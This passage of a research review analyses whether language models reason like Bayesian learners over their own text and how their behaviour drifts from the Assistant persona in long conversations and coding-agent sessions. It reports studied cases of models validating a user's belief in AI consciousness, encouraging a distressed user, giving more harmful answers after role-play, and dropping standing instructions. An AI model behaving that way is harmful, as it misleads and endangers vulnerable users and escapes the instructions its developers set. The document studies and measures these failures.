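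Falck and colleagues illustrate the point with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so they shouldn't change the model's average prediction. If the average does change, the model has created knowledge out of nothing, which they call an introspective hallucination.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed the models coin flips or numbers from a bell curve, had them generate up to 200 continuations, and compared these with continuations from a Bayesian model. For one check, they compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half. They also tested whether a flip was as closely related to much later flips as to the next one, as it should be, because the only connection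 between flips is the coin's unknown bias.

| Data | Items shown | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models pass; GPT-4 fails for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Failures are more frequent |
| Coin flips (Llama 2 and Mistral only) | 100 | 1,000 | Continuations drift steadily towards 1 |
| Bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fails |

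The martingale property rules out the drift towards 1, since the runs move in the same direction on average. GPT-3.5 passed the bell-curve check, but its numbers varied too little. Their variance was 0.71, whereas a Bayesian model's should be slightly above the true variance of 1 given in the prompt, because the model is also unsure of the mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words.

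To measure uncertainty, the researchers also estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and looked at how much the estimates varied. For a Bayesian model, the spread shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of flips observed, so quadrupling the flips halves it. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

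GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest the tuning may have made them less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 model on data like the test data made it more Bayesian, although it still didn't pass every check.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which is well supported if "Bayesian" means exact inference. But they acknowledge that a language model can only approximate Bayesian learning and that errors build up over a long continuation. If the model has a 1% chance at each flip of no longer behaving like a coin, about 63% of 100-flip continuations will go wrong somewhere. Falck and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on short continuations. The failures on bell-curve data and patient records are stronger evidence than the long runs of coin flips.

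*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures disprove an exact match with Bayesian prediction, but defends the weaker claim that a model can still predict a sequence almost as well as a Bayesian model would. It measures this by code length, the model's total loss over the sequence. If the two models' predictions stay close at each step, their total losses stay close too.

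This defence is reasonable for prediction, but it gives much less reassurance about text that a model generates for itself. Suppose the model's predictions differ from the Bayesian ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.001 per flip, on average over its own continuations. Over m flips the total is 0.001m, and by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event can then differ between the two by at most

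$$\sqrt{0.001\,m/2}$$

The upper limit is 11 percentage points after 25 flips, 22 after 100 and 71 after 1,000. These limits show why a model can look Bayesian over a short stretch and still drift far over a long one. Approximate inference rules out large systematic drift only when the errors are small compared with the length of the conversation.

In their later tests on newer models, Li and colleagues supplied the coin flips themselves, so those tests don't measure this kind of drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale approach and notes that if a model's predictions have the martingale property, they imply a hidden variable about which the model is uncertain, even if nobody specified a prior.

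*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the idea to written reasoning, much of which is also the model's own text. It tests whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning. Suppose a model that starts at 70% usually ends at 80%, and one that starts at 30% usually ends at 20%. Reasoning has made each model more confident in what it already believed, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Reasoning can change a belief for good reason, such as by revealing a mistake, but if the direction of the change is predictable, the model should have adjusted its belief at the start.

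Unlike a list of coin flips, a conversation also has a format that marks who wrote each part. Falck and colleagues deliberately hid this information. They could reach GPT-4 only through a chat interface, so they moved each flip it generated into the user's message before asking for the next. Their results show how models treat their own output when the format doesn't identify it as theirs. A model that recognises its own words might give them less weight, or might be more consistent with them.

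### A model that reads its own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) left the labels in place and changed what the model appeared to have said. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong.

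All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered directly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half of the time. Accuracy on individual turns fell over the course of the task. If Qwen3-32B's accuracy had been constant, its error rate would have been at least 4.5% on every turn, including the first.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning and compare to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". When the history was error-free, larger models were more accurate on turn 100, and the largest, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even these became less accurate when the history contained errors.

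An inference account predicts this result, since a record of mistakes is evidence of a careless speaker. The result doesn't violate the martingale property, because the researchers chose the mistakes, just as a user chooses a message.

The decline in ordinary runs is harder to explain. There the model made its own mistakes, and with fixed habits, runs that began badly should have got worse and runs that began well should have improved, leaving the average error rate unchanged. In the example of the careful and careless authors, with a starting weight of 20%, ten clean sentences lower the chance of an error from 14% to 10.4%. Sinha and colleagues didn't see this kind of improvement. After an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, and in the largest models it was close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. Part of the decline evidently comes from the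 length of the context itself. The rest might come from models overreacting to their own mistakes, but the experiment doesn't measure how much an ideal reader would update.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3. With thinking enabled, the models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Asking a model not trained to reason before answering to write out its steps or check its answers wasn't enough, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped.

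Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of the thinking models. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the text in the same manner. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work on each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. So a model can evidently perform a task correctly despite strong evidence that the speaker is careless, at least when it can work out the correct answer. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would also protect tone or values, where the model has no list of numbers to consult.

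### Conversations between models

The best-known case of two copies of one model talking to each other suggests that average belief can shift during such conversations, although one might expect it to stay constant because no person adds anything after the opening. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of that model went the same way. The copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged little but symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

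Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in other models. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When copies of the same model talked to each other, the conversations began in a similar region for all models, then moved towards a different region for each model. The same thing happened when they didn't assign the copies opposing sides. When they ran selected conversations three times, the runs ended in similar regions.

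One of their measures is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and Ko and Geiping treat values above one as a sign of separation. For any two models A and B, this ratio works out as

$$1 + \frac{\text{spread of } B + (\text{distance between the centres})^2}{\text{spread of } A}$$

It therefore exceeds one for any two groups of points, and would be about two for groups from the same distribution. Four of the eight models listed scored below two.

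The differences in style are more convincing. An automated judge scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself and Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12.

These end states could be samples from a prior. If most of a model's prior weight is on one kind of speaker, most of its conversations will end with that speaker. If so, the speaker's habits should already be visible in the first few turns of most conversations, and a minority of conversations should end in a different state. The three repeated runs are too few to check this, because even if 70% of conversations ended in one state and 30% in another, three runs would all agree 37% of the time.

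Claude Opus 4's conversations are a problem for this explanation. If over 90% of them end in blissful symbols, a prior over unchanging characters would have to give over 90% of its weight to characters who write in symbols, and most conversations would also open that way. They open with philosophy instead and drift systematically towards symbols, which the simplest persona account rules out because its characters don't change.

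A more flexible account can accommodate it, because conversations have a typical course. People thank each other much more often near the end of a conversation than at the start, and a perfect predictor of such text would reproduce that pattern. A model might likewise predict that two friendly AI systems will become steadily more effusive. But an account this flexible rules out very little unless someone states the expected course in advance.

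It is also doubtful that two copies of a model in conversation are reading their own predictions. Chat software normally presents each copy's words to the other as a user's messages, but these are long, polished assistant replies, unlike the human writing the model would predict from a user. For the martingale property, they count as text from an outside source, even though the same weights produced them. Each copy could then keep updating in the same direction without breaking Bayes' rule. This would fit an explanation that Ko and Geiping cite, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

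When the researchers paired different models, the two models' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end states. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, though it appears in only one of the listed pairs. Haiku may have moved less because it has a firmer prior or because its partners' replies carried less evidence, and these distances don't distinguish between the two explanations.

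Ko and Geiping came closest to a direct test by giving the models the same questionnaire about the topic after every turn. When copies of the same model talked to each other without assigned sides, their support settled at a level that varied from model to model, and they didn't become steadily more extreme. This counts against the idea that a model's own words always amplify its opinions. It also shows that style and opinion can behave differently in the same conversation.

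To distinguish random sampling from systematic drift, researchers could have one model write both sides of a conversation as one continuous text, ask it the same question at regular intervals, and repeat this several hundred times. If the model is inferring a fixed character, its answers should gradually spread out across runs while their average stays level.

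## Behaviour measured in long conversations and agent sessions

The simplest inference account of a long session assumes that one character speaks throughout and that every step adds evidence about which character it is. The log odds of some other character against the Assistant persona then rise linearly, as in the Bayesian scaling law. If they start at −6 and each step adds 0.1 on average, the two characters become equally probable at step 60. Researchers can check four predictions of this account without knowing the starting log odds or the average increase per step.

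Drift should grow as relevant text accumulates, then level off once the other character's probability is close to one, because behaviour then matches that character's habits.

The change should also be sudden compared with the length of the session. In this example, the probability of the other character rises from 10% to 90% between steps 38 and 82, which would look like a jump in a session of several thousand steps.

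The content of the context should matter more than its length. Text that the Assistant and the other character are equally likely to write is no evidence of which one is writing, so no amount of it should shift the model away from the Assistant.

Drift should be harder to reverse the longer it has lasted, because the log odds keep rising after the behaviour has stopped changing. They rise from 4 at step 100 to 94 at step 1,000, although the model behaves almost identically at both points. If each sentence typical of the Assistant lowers the log odds by 1, returning to even odds takes 4 such sentences at step 100 and 94 at step 1,000.

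### A measure of distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. The first two date from 2024, and none of the three reasoned before answering.

They listed 275 roles, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards. They told each model to play each role, using five different instructions, and asked it 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. That made 1,200 replies per role. After discarding the replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per role. They also averaged the activations from each model's ordinary replies to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference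 between the ordinary average and the average role:

$$\mathbf a = \bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf h_r$$

where **h**ᵣ is the vector for role r and R is the number of roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number for how Assistant-like the reply is.

Two checks suggest that the axis isn't arbitrary. When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, they found a similar one, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Steering also had the expected effect. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

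To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. They moved much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI. This happened with all three models tested, whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user.

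### The latest message or the whole conversation

The average position in these emotional and philosophical conversations fell over successive turns. This decline is consistent with a model that accumulates evidence, but also with one that reacts only to the latest message, because the user's messages changed too.

Lu and colleagues therefore converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

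A running total of evidence should produce the opposite pattern. Each message would add its evidence to what had come before, so it would predict the movement well and the position less well. Now suppose that position depends only on the latest message, and that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in movement:

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

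For ρ = 0.8, the share is 10%. A correlation of this size is plausible because successive messages in a conversation are usually about the same thing. Random variation in the replies would lower the share further. The measured figures are therefore close to what a model with no running total would produce.

These results don't prove that earlier text has no effect. A user who has discussed a bereavement for ten turns writes differently in the eleventh, so the latest message contains information about the earlier conversation. The regression also included no separate measure of the earlier text, and that text might explain some of the variance that the latest message didn't.

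Fairly consistently, requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience or write in a particular author's voice moved them away from it.

### The same question after different contexts

Asking the same question after different contexts separates the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation more cleanly. Ding and colleagues did this with 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI.

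Their most detailed tests used the session of 9,643 agent steps that led to the Python answer. At 12 points between steps 100 and 8,800, they copied the context, asked a question on the copy and discarded the copy, so that no question could influence the session or a later answer. They had 25 questions but based their main results on five about the coding assistant, such as what its favourite language is and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs.

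For comparison, they asked the same questions after filler text with the same number of characters and turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every answer without being told which context had come before it. A score of 3 meant that the answer was fully in the assistant's usual manner of speaking, and 0 meant that it made a personal claim with no reservations. They measured drift as the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

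The score fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models, which came from ten organisations. (One of the 17, Kimi K2.6, took the test at only one point in the session.) Here are some of the results, with the last column calculated from unrounded scores:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
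| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The size of the fall could not be predicted from a model's developer or from whether it was built to reason. Claude Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues treat as a puzzling exception among the Claude models, had little room to fall because its score after filler was already 0.88. Another of their tests, which asked for a single command with no introduction, suggests that the session did affect it, since its answers were typically almost eight times as long after the session as after filler. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a stable model because it scored high in both conditions.

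The drift was also confined to certain kinds of question. Of the 22 models that answered five factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 showed no fall. Among six models that drifted, the average fall was 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user and 0.09 on questions such as "Are you a person?". The models were still clear that they were AI systems, but how freely they expressed tastes and feelings had changed.

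The score depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 gave the same score to 61% of 190 answers, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.42). The average score fell by 0.32 under both judges. The shift also appeared in simple counts of features such as hedging phrases, named favourites and length, which don't require a judge.

The problem is more serious for Claude Sonnet 5, the model that Ding and colleagues tested on all 57 sessions. The main judge found an average fall of 0.17. Across five judges, the results ranged from a fall of that size to a rise of 0.12, with a consensus of 0.04, or about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models was more stable, as every judge found more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models vary just as widely. In tests from September 2026, the score fell by 1.20 for Claude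 Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra.

In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that a Claude model had written. For GPT-5 or Gemini, the assistant turns in the context therefore came from another model with a different manner, so the test partly measures how readily a model adopts another model's style. Nobody has yet tested whether all 23 models would drift as far after sessions they had written themselves.

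### Growth and sudden change

The 12 points in the long session come too late to show how drift begins, so Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at earlier points. They collected 25 answers per model and context at each point. The table shows how far the score fell.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
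| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 behaves roughly as the simplest account predicts. Its score is unchanged at step 5, is 0.68 lower at step 25, and shows no clear trend after that. Haiku 4.5 seems to change a little sooner, as would happen if the other character had a higher prior weight or each step provided more evidence. The estimates are rough, with a typical margin of about 0.4 either way. The change in Sonnet 4.6 between steps 5 and 25 is only about twice its standard error, and no measurement between those steps shows whether it was sudden or gradual.

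Sonnet 4.5's result is harder to explain by accumulation, because its score had already fallen by 0.68 at step 1, when almost nothing had accumulated. Either the opening of a real session is very strong evidence for a more personal speaker, or Sonnet 4.5 answers more guardedly after nonsense than after a sensible message.

After the first measurement, drift either doesn't grow or grows too little to detect. In the tests of Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, drift was present at the first point measured and was 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. This isn't quite a fair test of accumulation, because Ding and colleagues had cut each context to about 30,000 characters, so a question at step 8,800 followed roughly as much text as one at step 1,300. When they repeated the test with complete contexts, drift changed by 0.01 from the start of a session to its end, with a 95%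 interval from −0.17 to 0.18. That rules out a large increase, but Sonnet 5's average drift was only 0.17, so it could have doubled without the test detecting it.

A flat curve doesn't refute the simplest account by itself, because behaviour should level off once the probability of the other character is close to one. It does mean that whatever accumulates must affect behaviour early. This evidence suggests that developers worried about an agent changing gradually over ten hours should also look at the first few minutes.

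The conversations that Lu and colleagues generated show growth over up to 15 turns in emotional and philosophical talk, but the user's messages also changed over those turns. The published curves provide little evidence about sudden change because they are averages over many conversations. In individual examples, the position fell gradually, but the behaviour could still have changed abruptly. The account predicts this combination if log odds are a linear function of the activations, as Bigelow and colleagues assume in their model of steering.

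### Which text causes the drift

Both studies support the prediction that content matters. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, 15 turns about grief had a large effect, while 15 turns about code had little. Ding and colleagues found more drift after real sessions than after filler of the same length. This is the easiest of the four predictions to satisfy, since under almost any theory of language models a prompt's content can affect the answer.

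Ding and colleagues replaced each context with a shuffled version or with text from an unrelated session, and neither changed Sonnet 5's average score by more than 0.02. If the steps of a session were independent pieces of evidence about the speaker, their order wouldn't matter, and any session with the same kind of speaker would have about the same effect. So the result fits the inference account better than an explanation in which the model becomes attached to a particular project or follows the story of a particular working day.

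On the same model, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as Codex CLI sessions. The difference could reflect the assistant's voice in each set of sessions, although the people and projects also differed.

Another comparison complicates the claim that meaningless text carries no evidence. After a real session, Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 lower than after nonsense Latin and 0.68 lower than with no earlier context. If both figures describe the same sessions, nonsense alone lowered the score by 0.48. Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a fixed character's behaviour in this way. Perhaps the nonsense is weak evidence that this isn't an ordinary chat, or perhaps any long text reduces the effect of post-training.

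Labels that show who said what also affect drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had models play clients with assigned personalities and asked them at intervals about the client's worries, emotions and motives. The models' answers strayed less from their initial ones when each line of the history was labelled as the client's own or the partner's than when the history was a standard transcript, even though the words and their order were the same. This held for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. The experiment tested assigned characters rather than the Assistant, but an inference about a speaker should depend on knowing which lines that speaker wrote.

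### Reversing the drift

If the log odds start at a negative value b, reach zero at step n\* and keep rising at the same rate, then at a later step n they are

$$L_n = |b|\left(\frac{n}{n^*} - 1\right)$$

If the crossover comes at step 25, restoring the Assistant should take contrary evidence of 3|b| at step 100 and 351|b| at step 8,800, which is 117 times as much.

Ding and colleagues restored the usual register by adding a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which contained a reminder that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences and an example of a correctly formatted command. With it added, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.00 out of 3 over the 12 points in the long session, so it must have worked about as well at step 8,800 as at step 100. Sonnet 4.5 still scored 3 on all five questions after 20 further turns of routine coding talk.

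This result seems to clearly contradict the prediction that older drift is harder to reverse, but the test has two weaknesses. The contexts were again about 30,000 characters long, so none contained thousands of steps. The reminder also nearly specifies the answers that earn a high score. Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 1.47 after filler, so a score of 3.00 isn't a return to its earlier state. A character with strong views on Python could obey an instruction to have none, so obedience wouldn't show which character the model had inferred.

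Placebos avoid the second weakness. In tests of Sonnet 5 on ten sessions, Ding and colleagues replaced the reminder with exchanges of the same shape about other matters:

| Text added before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Converting units | 2.00 |
| Writing numbered summaries | 2.16 |
| Reminder and formatted command | 2.91 |
| Reminder at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

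Four messages about headings, unit conversions or summaries raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62. Over the whole corpus, real sessions had lowered Sonnet 5's score by only 0.17 relative to filler. A few turns of unrelated, businesslike text can therefore offset more than the average drift. This is hard to reconcile with a large running total of evidence, unless recent text counts for much more than old text.

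Compaction provides another test, because it removes most of the accumulated text. Over 169 compactions, the average change in drift was −0.03, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.02. This is consistent with the simplest account, because a model whose log odds were far above zero might lose much of the evidence and still behave the same way. Compaction could also have restored the Assistant too briefly for the measurements to detect. In the long session, the measurements after compaction came 100 steps later, and Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had originally drifted within 25 steps.

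Lu and colleagues describe one conversation in which Qwen moved back toward the Assistant end without a reminder. An opening message had given Qwen a criminal role, which moved it far from that end, and it then answered several unethical requests. As the user asked for ordinary explanations, its position gradually rose back to the normal range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The inference account predicts gradual recovery when ordinary questions and helpful answers are evidence for the Assistant, but a model that mainly follows recent messages would recover too. A single conversation also can't show whether recovery takes longer after a longer lapse.

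A direct test would vary how long drift lasts, keep all the text in the context, and count how many neutral turns the model needs to recover. Neither study did this. Of the four predictions, the one about reversal fits the evidence so far least well. It also depends most on old evidence continuing to influence the model as strongly as before.

### Manner and harmful conduct

The two studies seem to disagree about coding. Models stayed within the Assistant's range in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but their answers changed after Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. Qwen 3 32B, which was in both studies, stayed within its normal range in the first, but in the second its score fell after all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.47.

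Session length may explain part of the difference in results, but the studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations while a model helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask personal questions. A model could remain a conventional assistant throughout the work and still answer a personal question more freely afterwards.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the axis controls the register they were scoring. They steered Qwen 3 32B towards the Assistant end after it had drifted. As they increased the steering, its position on the axis recovered, but its score on the questions fell slightly. At least with the one layer and the strengths they tried, moving the model closer to the Assistant on the axis didn't make it sound more like the Assistant.

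Ding and colleagues found modest practical effects. Four Claude models followed an instruction to give one command with no introduction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though some gave much longer answers. For Sonnet 4.6, the effect disappeared when the instruction specified the exact output. Ding and colleagues also report that newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly even after a long session.

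The accumulated context seemed to help during the work. The researchers stopped the long session at 25 points and had three models choose the next tool call. Their choices were closer to the agent's actual call when they had read that session than when they had read an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6, this advantage nearly vanished when the next step belonged to a different kind of task, so it probably came from file names and error messages rather than from any change of character. The advantage is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6 once the researchers counted unusable calls as failures.

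None of these tests gave the models an opportunity to do serious harm, and Ding and colleagues say their measure shouldn't be used to support claims about safety. A change in manner, such as naming a favourite language, is not by itself a reason to expect an assistant to take harmful actions, such as deleting someone's files.

Lu and colleagues looked for a link with harmful conduct. They produced 2,750 opening turns by giving models different roles and harmless questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The position of the opening reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but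 the demon gave more harmful answers. However, these positions came from assigned roles, not from drift over a long conversation.

Their evidence about drift itself consists of individual conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen expressed reservations at first but eventually told the user that they were in touch with something real. In another, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. In both cases, the model's position on the axis fell as the conversation went on.

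To test whether the position contributed to these replies, Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with the same user messages while preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At several layers, they applied

$$\mathbf h \leftarrow \mathbf h - \mathbf v \,\min\big(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

where **h** is the activation, **v** is the axis and τ is the lowest projection allowed. The formula changes nothing while the projection is above τ and otherwise raises it to τ. With this limit in place, Qwen expressed more doubt about its consciousness and Llama recognised the user's distress. The same method cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the position affects conduct in these models. It doesn't show how often real users cause such a decline,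 since the researchers either scripted the conversations or had a model play the user.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The post gives no figures for how behaviour changed with length. Forgetting instructions is a different failure from the one that the simplest inference account describes, because it can lead a model to misbehave without any change in its character.

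## Why early context loses influence

A Bayesian reader who assumes that one character speaks throughout a session does not discount evidence for being old. A revealing remark from the first minute should therefore count as much after ten hours as it did at the time.

Language models give older text less weight than recent text. In the coin-flip experiments, older flips counted for less than new ones. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for most of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, and Ding and colleagues restored an assistant's usual manner with one short exchange. Early text may lose influence because it gets a smaller share of the network's attention, or because long inputs impair everything a model does. The model might also be estimating something that can change, in which case an ideal reader would discount old evidence too.

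### Sharing attention

Each attention layer contains several heads, which gather information separately. When a head processes token t, it gives every token j so far a score e for how well the two match, then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(e_{t,j})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(e_{t,i})}$$

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it can give more weight to one token only by giving less to others. If all tokens scored equally, a 200-token instruction would receive 40% of the weight in a context of 500 tokens and 5% in one of 4,000. But a growing context doesn't have to dilute the instruction much. If the instruction's tokens scored 5 points higher than the rest, it would still receive 89% of the weight at 4,000 tokens.

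Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for this effect in Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. They had two copies of the 70B chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context). One such prompt told the model to reply only in French. For each round, the researchers reran the model with a test question in place of its partner's message and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, as the rounds went on, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

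Diluted attention could explain why a model stops following its instruction to reply in French, but not why it adopts its partner's instruction. A model that had only stopped following its own instruction would return to its default behaviour, so the content of the newer text must matter too. Similarly, when Ko and Geiping paired different models, how a model ended up behaving depended on its partner.

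To find the cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before its next one. If attention were spread equally over all tokens, the share would instead decline smoothly with every added token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

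The paper explains the steps geometrically. In a simplified transformer, the vectors for the model's own tokens stay within the narrow cone of directions that the system prompt occupies, while a user's tokens can widen the cone. The paper proves that random user tokens will fill the whole space after about four tokens per dimension. The 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, so this guarantee requires about 33,000 tokens, eight times Llama 2's context window. The theory gives a reason for the direction of the effect but doesn't predict how large it will be within eight rounds.

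Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show "merely the co-occurrence" of fading instructions and fading attention. They also tried split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down the other weights to compensate. With a power of 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. Extra attention can evidently improve compliance, but it might do so even if something other than fading attention caused the original decline.

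### Instructions that models remember but don't follow

Later work confirms that compliance can fall over a conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises evidence that it also falls as the number of instructions and the length of the input increase. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) found large differences between current models. They gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation on related subjects without repeating the rule. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell 10 points between those turns, and it accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had none. The rapid fading seen in Llama 2 is therefore not general among current models.

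Zhu and Yuan also asked each model, on a separate copy of the conversation, what the rule was. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state it. (Their score also counts an answer as a failure if it keeps the rule but doesn't complete the user's request, so some of these may not be broken rules.)

When a model breaks an early rule but can recite it if asked, plain forgetting can't explain the lapse. Diluted attention could, because a question about the rule gives the rule's tokens high attention scores, while an ordinary request may not. The lapse is also compatible with the model inferring what kind of character is speaking, since a character who breaks a rule can still recite it.

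Workload may also explain some of the apparent effect of an instruction's age. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that compliance fell as models had more to do at once, even though the instruction stayed in the same place. In real sessions, requests often become harder as the work goes on, so a model may break an early instruction because the current task is harder rather than because the instruction is old.

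### Length without competition

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated input length from the difficulty of finding information in the input. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

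Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank spaces as the filler, and when they put all the relevant information just before the question. It still fell by a similar amount when they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. Competition for attention from the filler therefore can't be the whole explanation.

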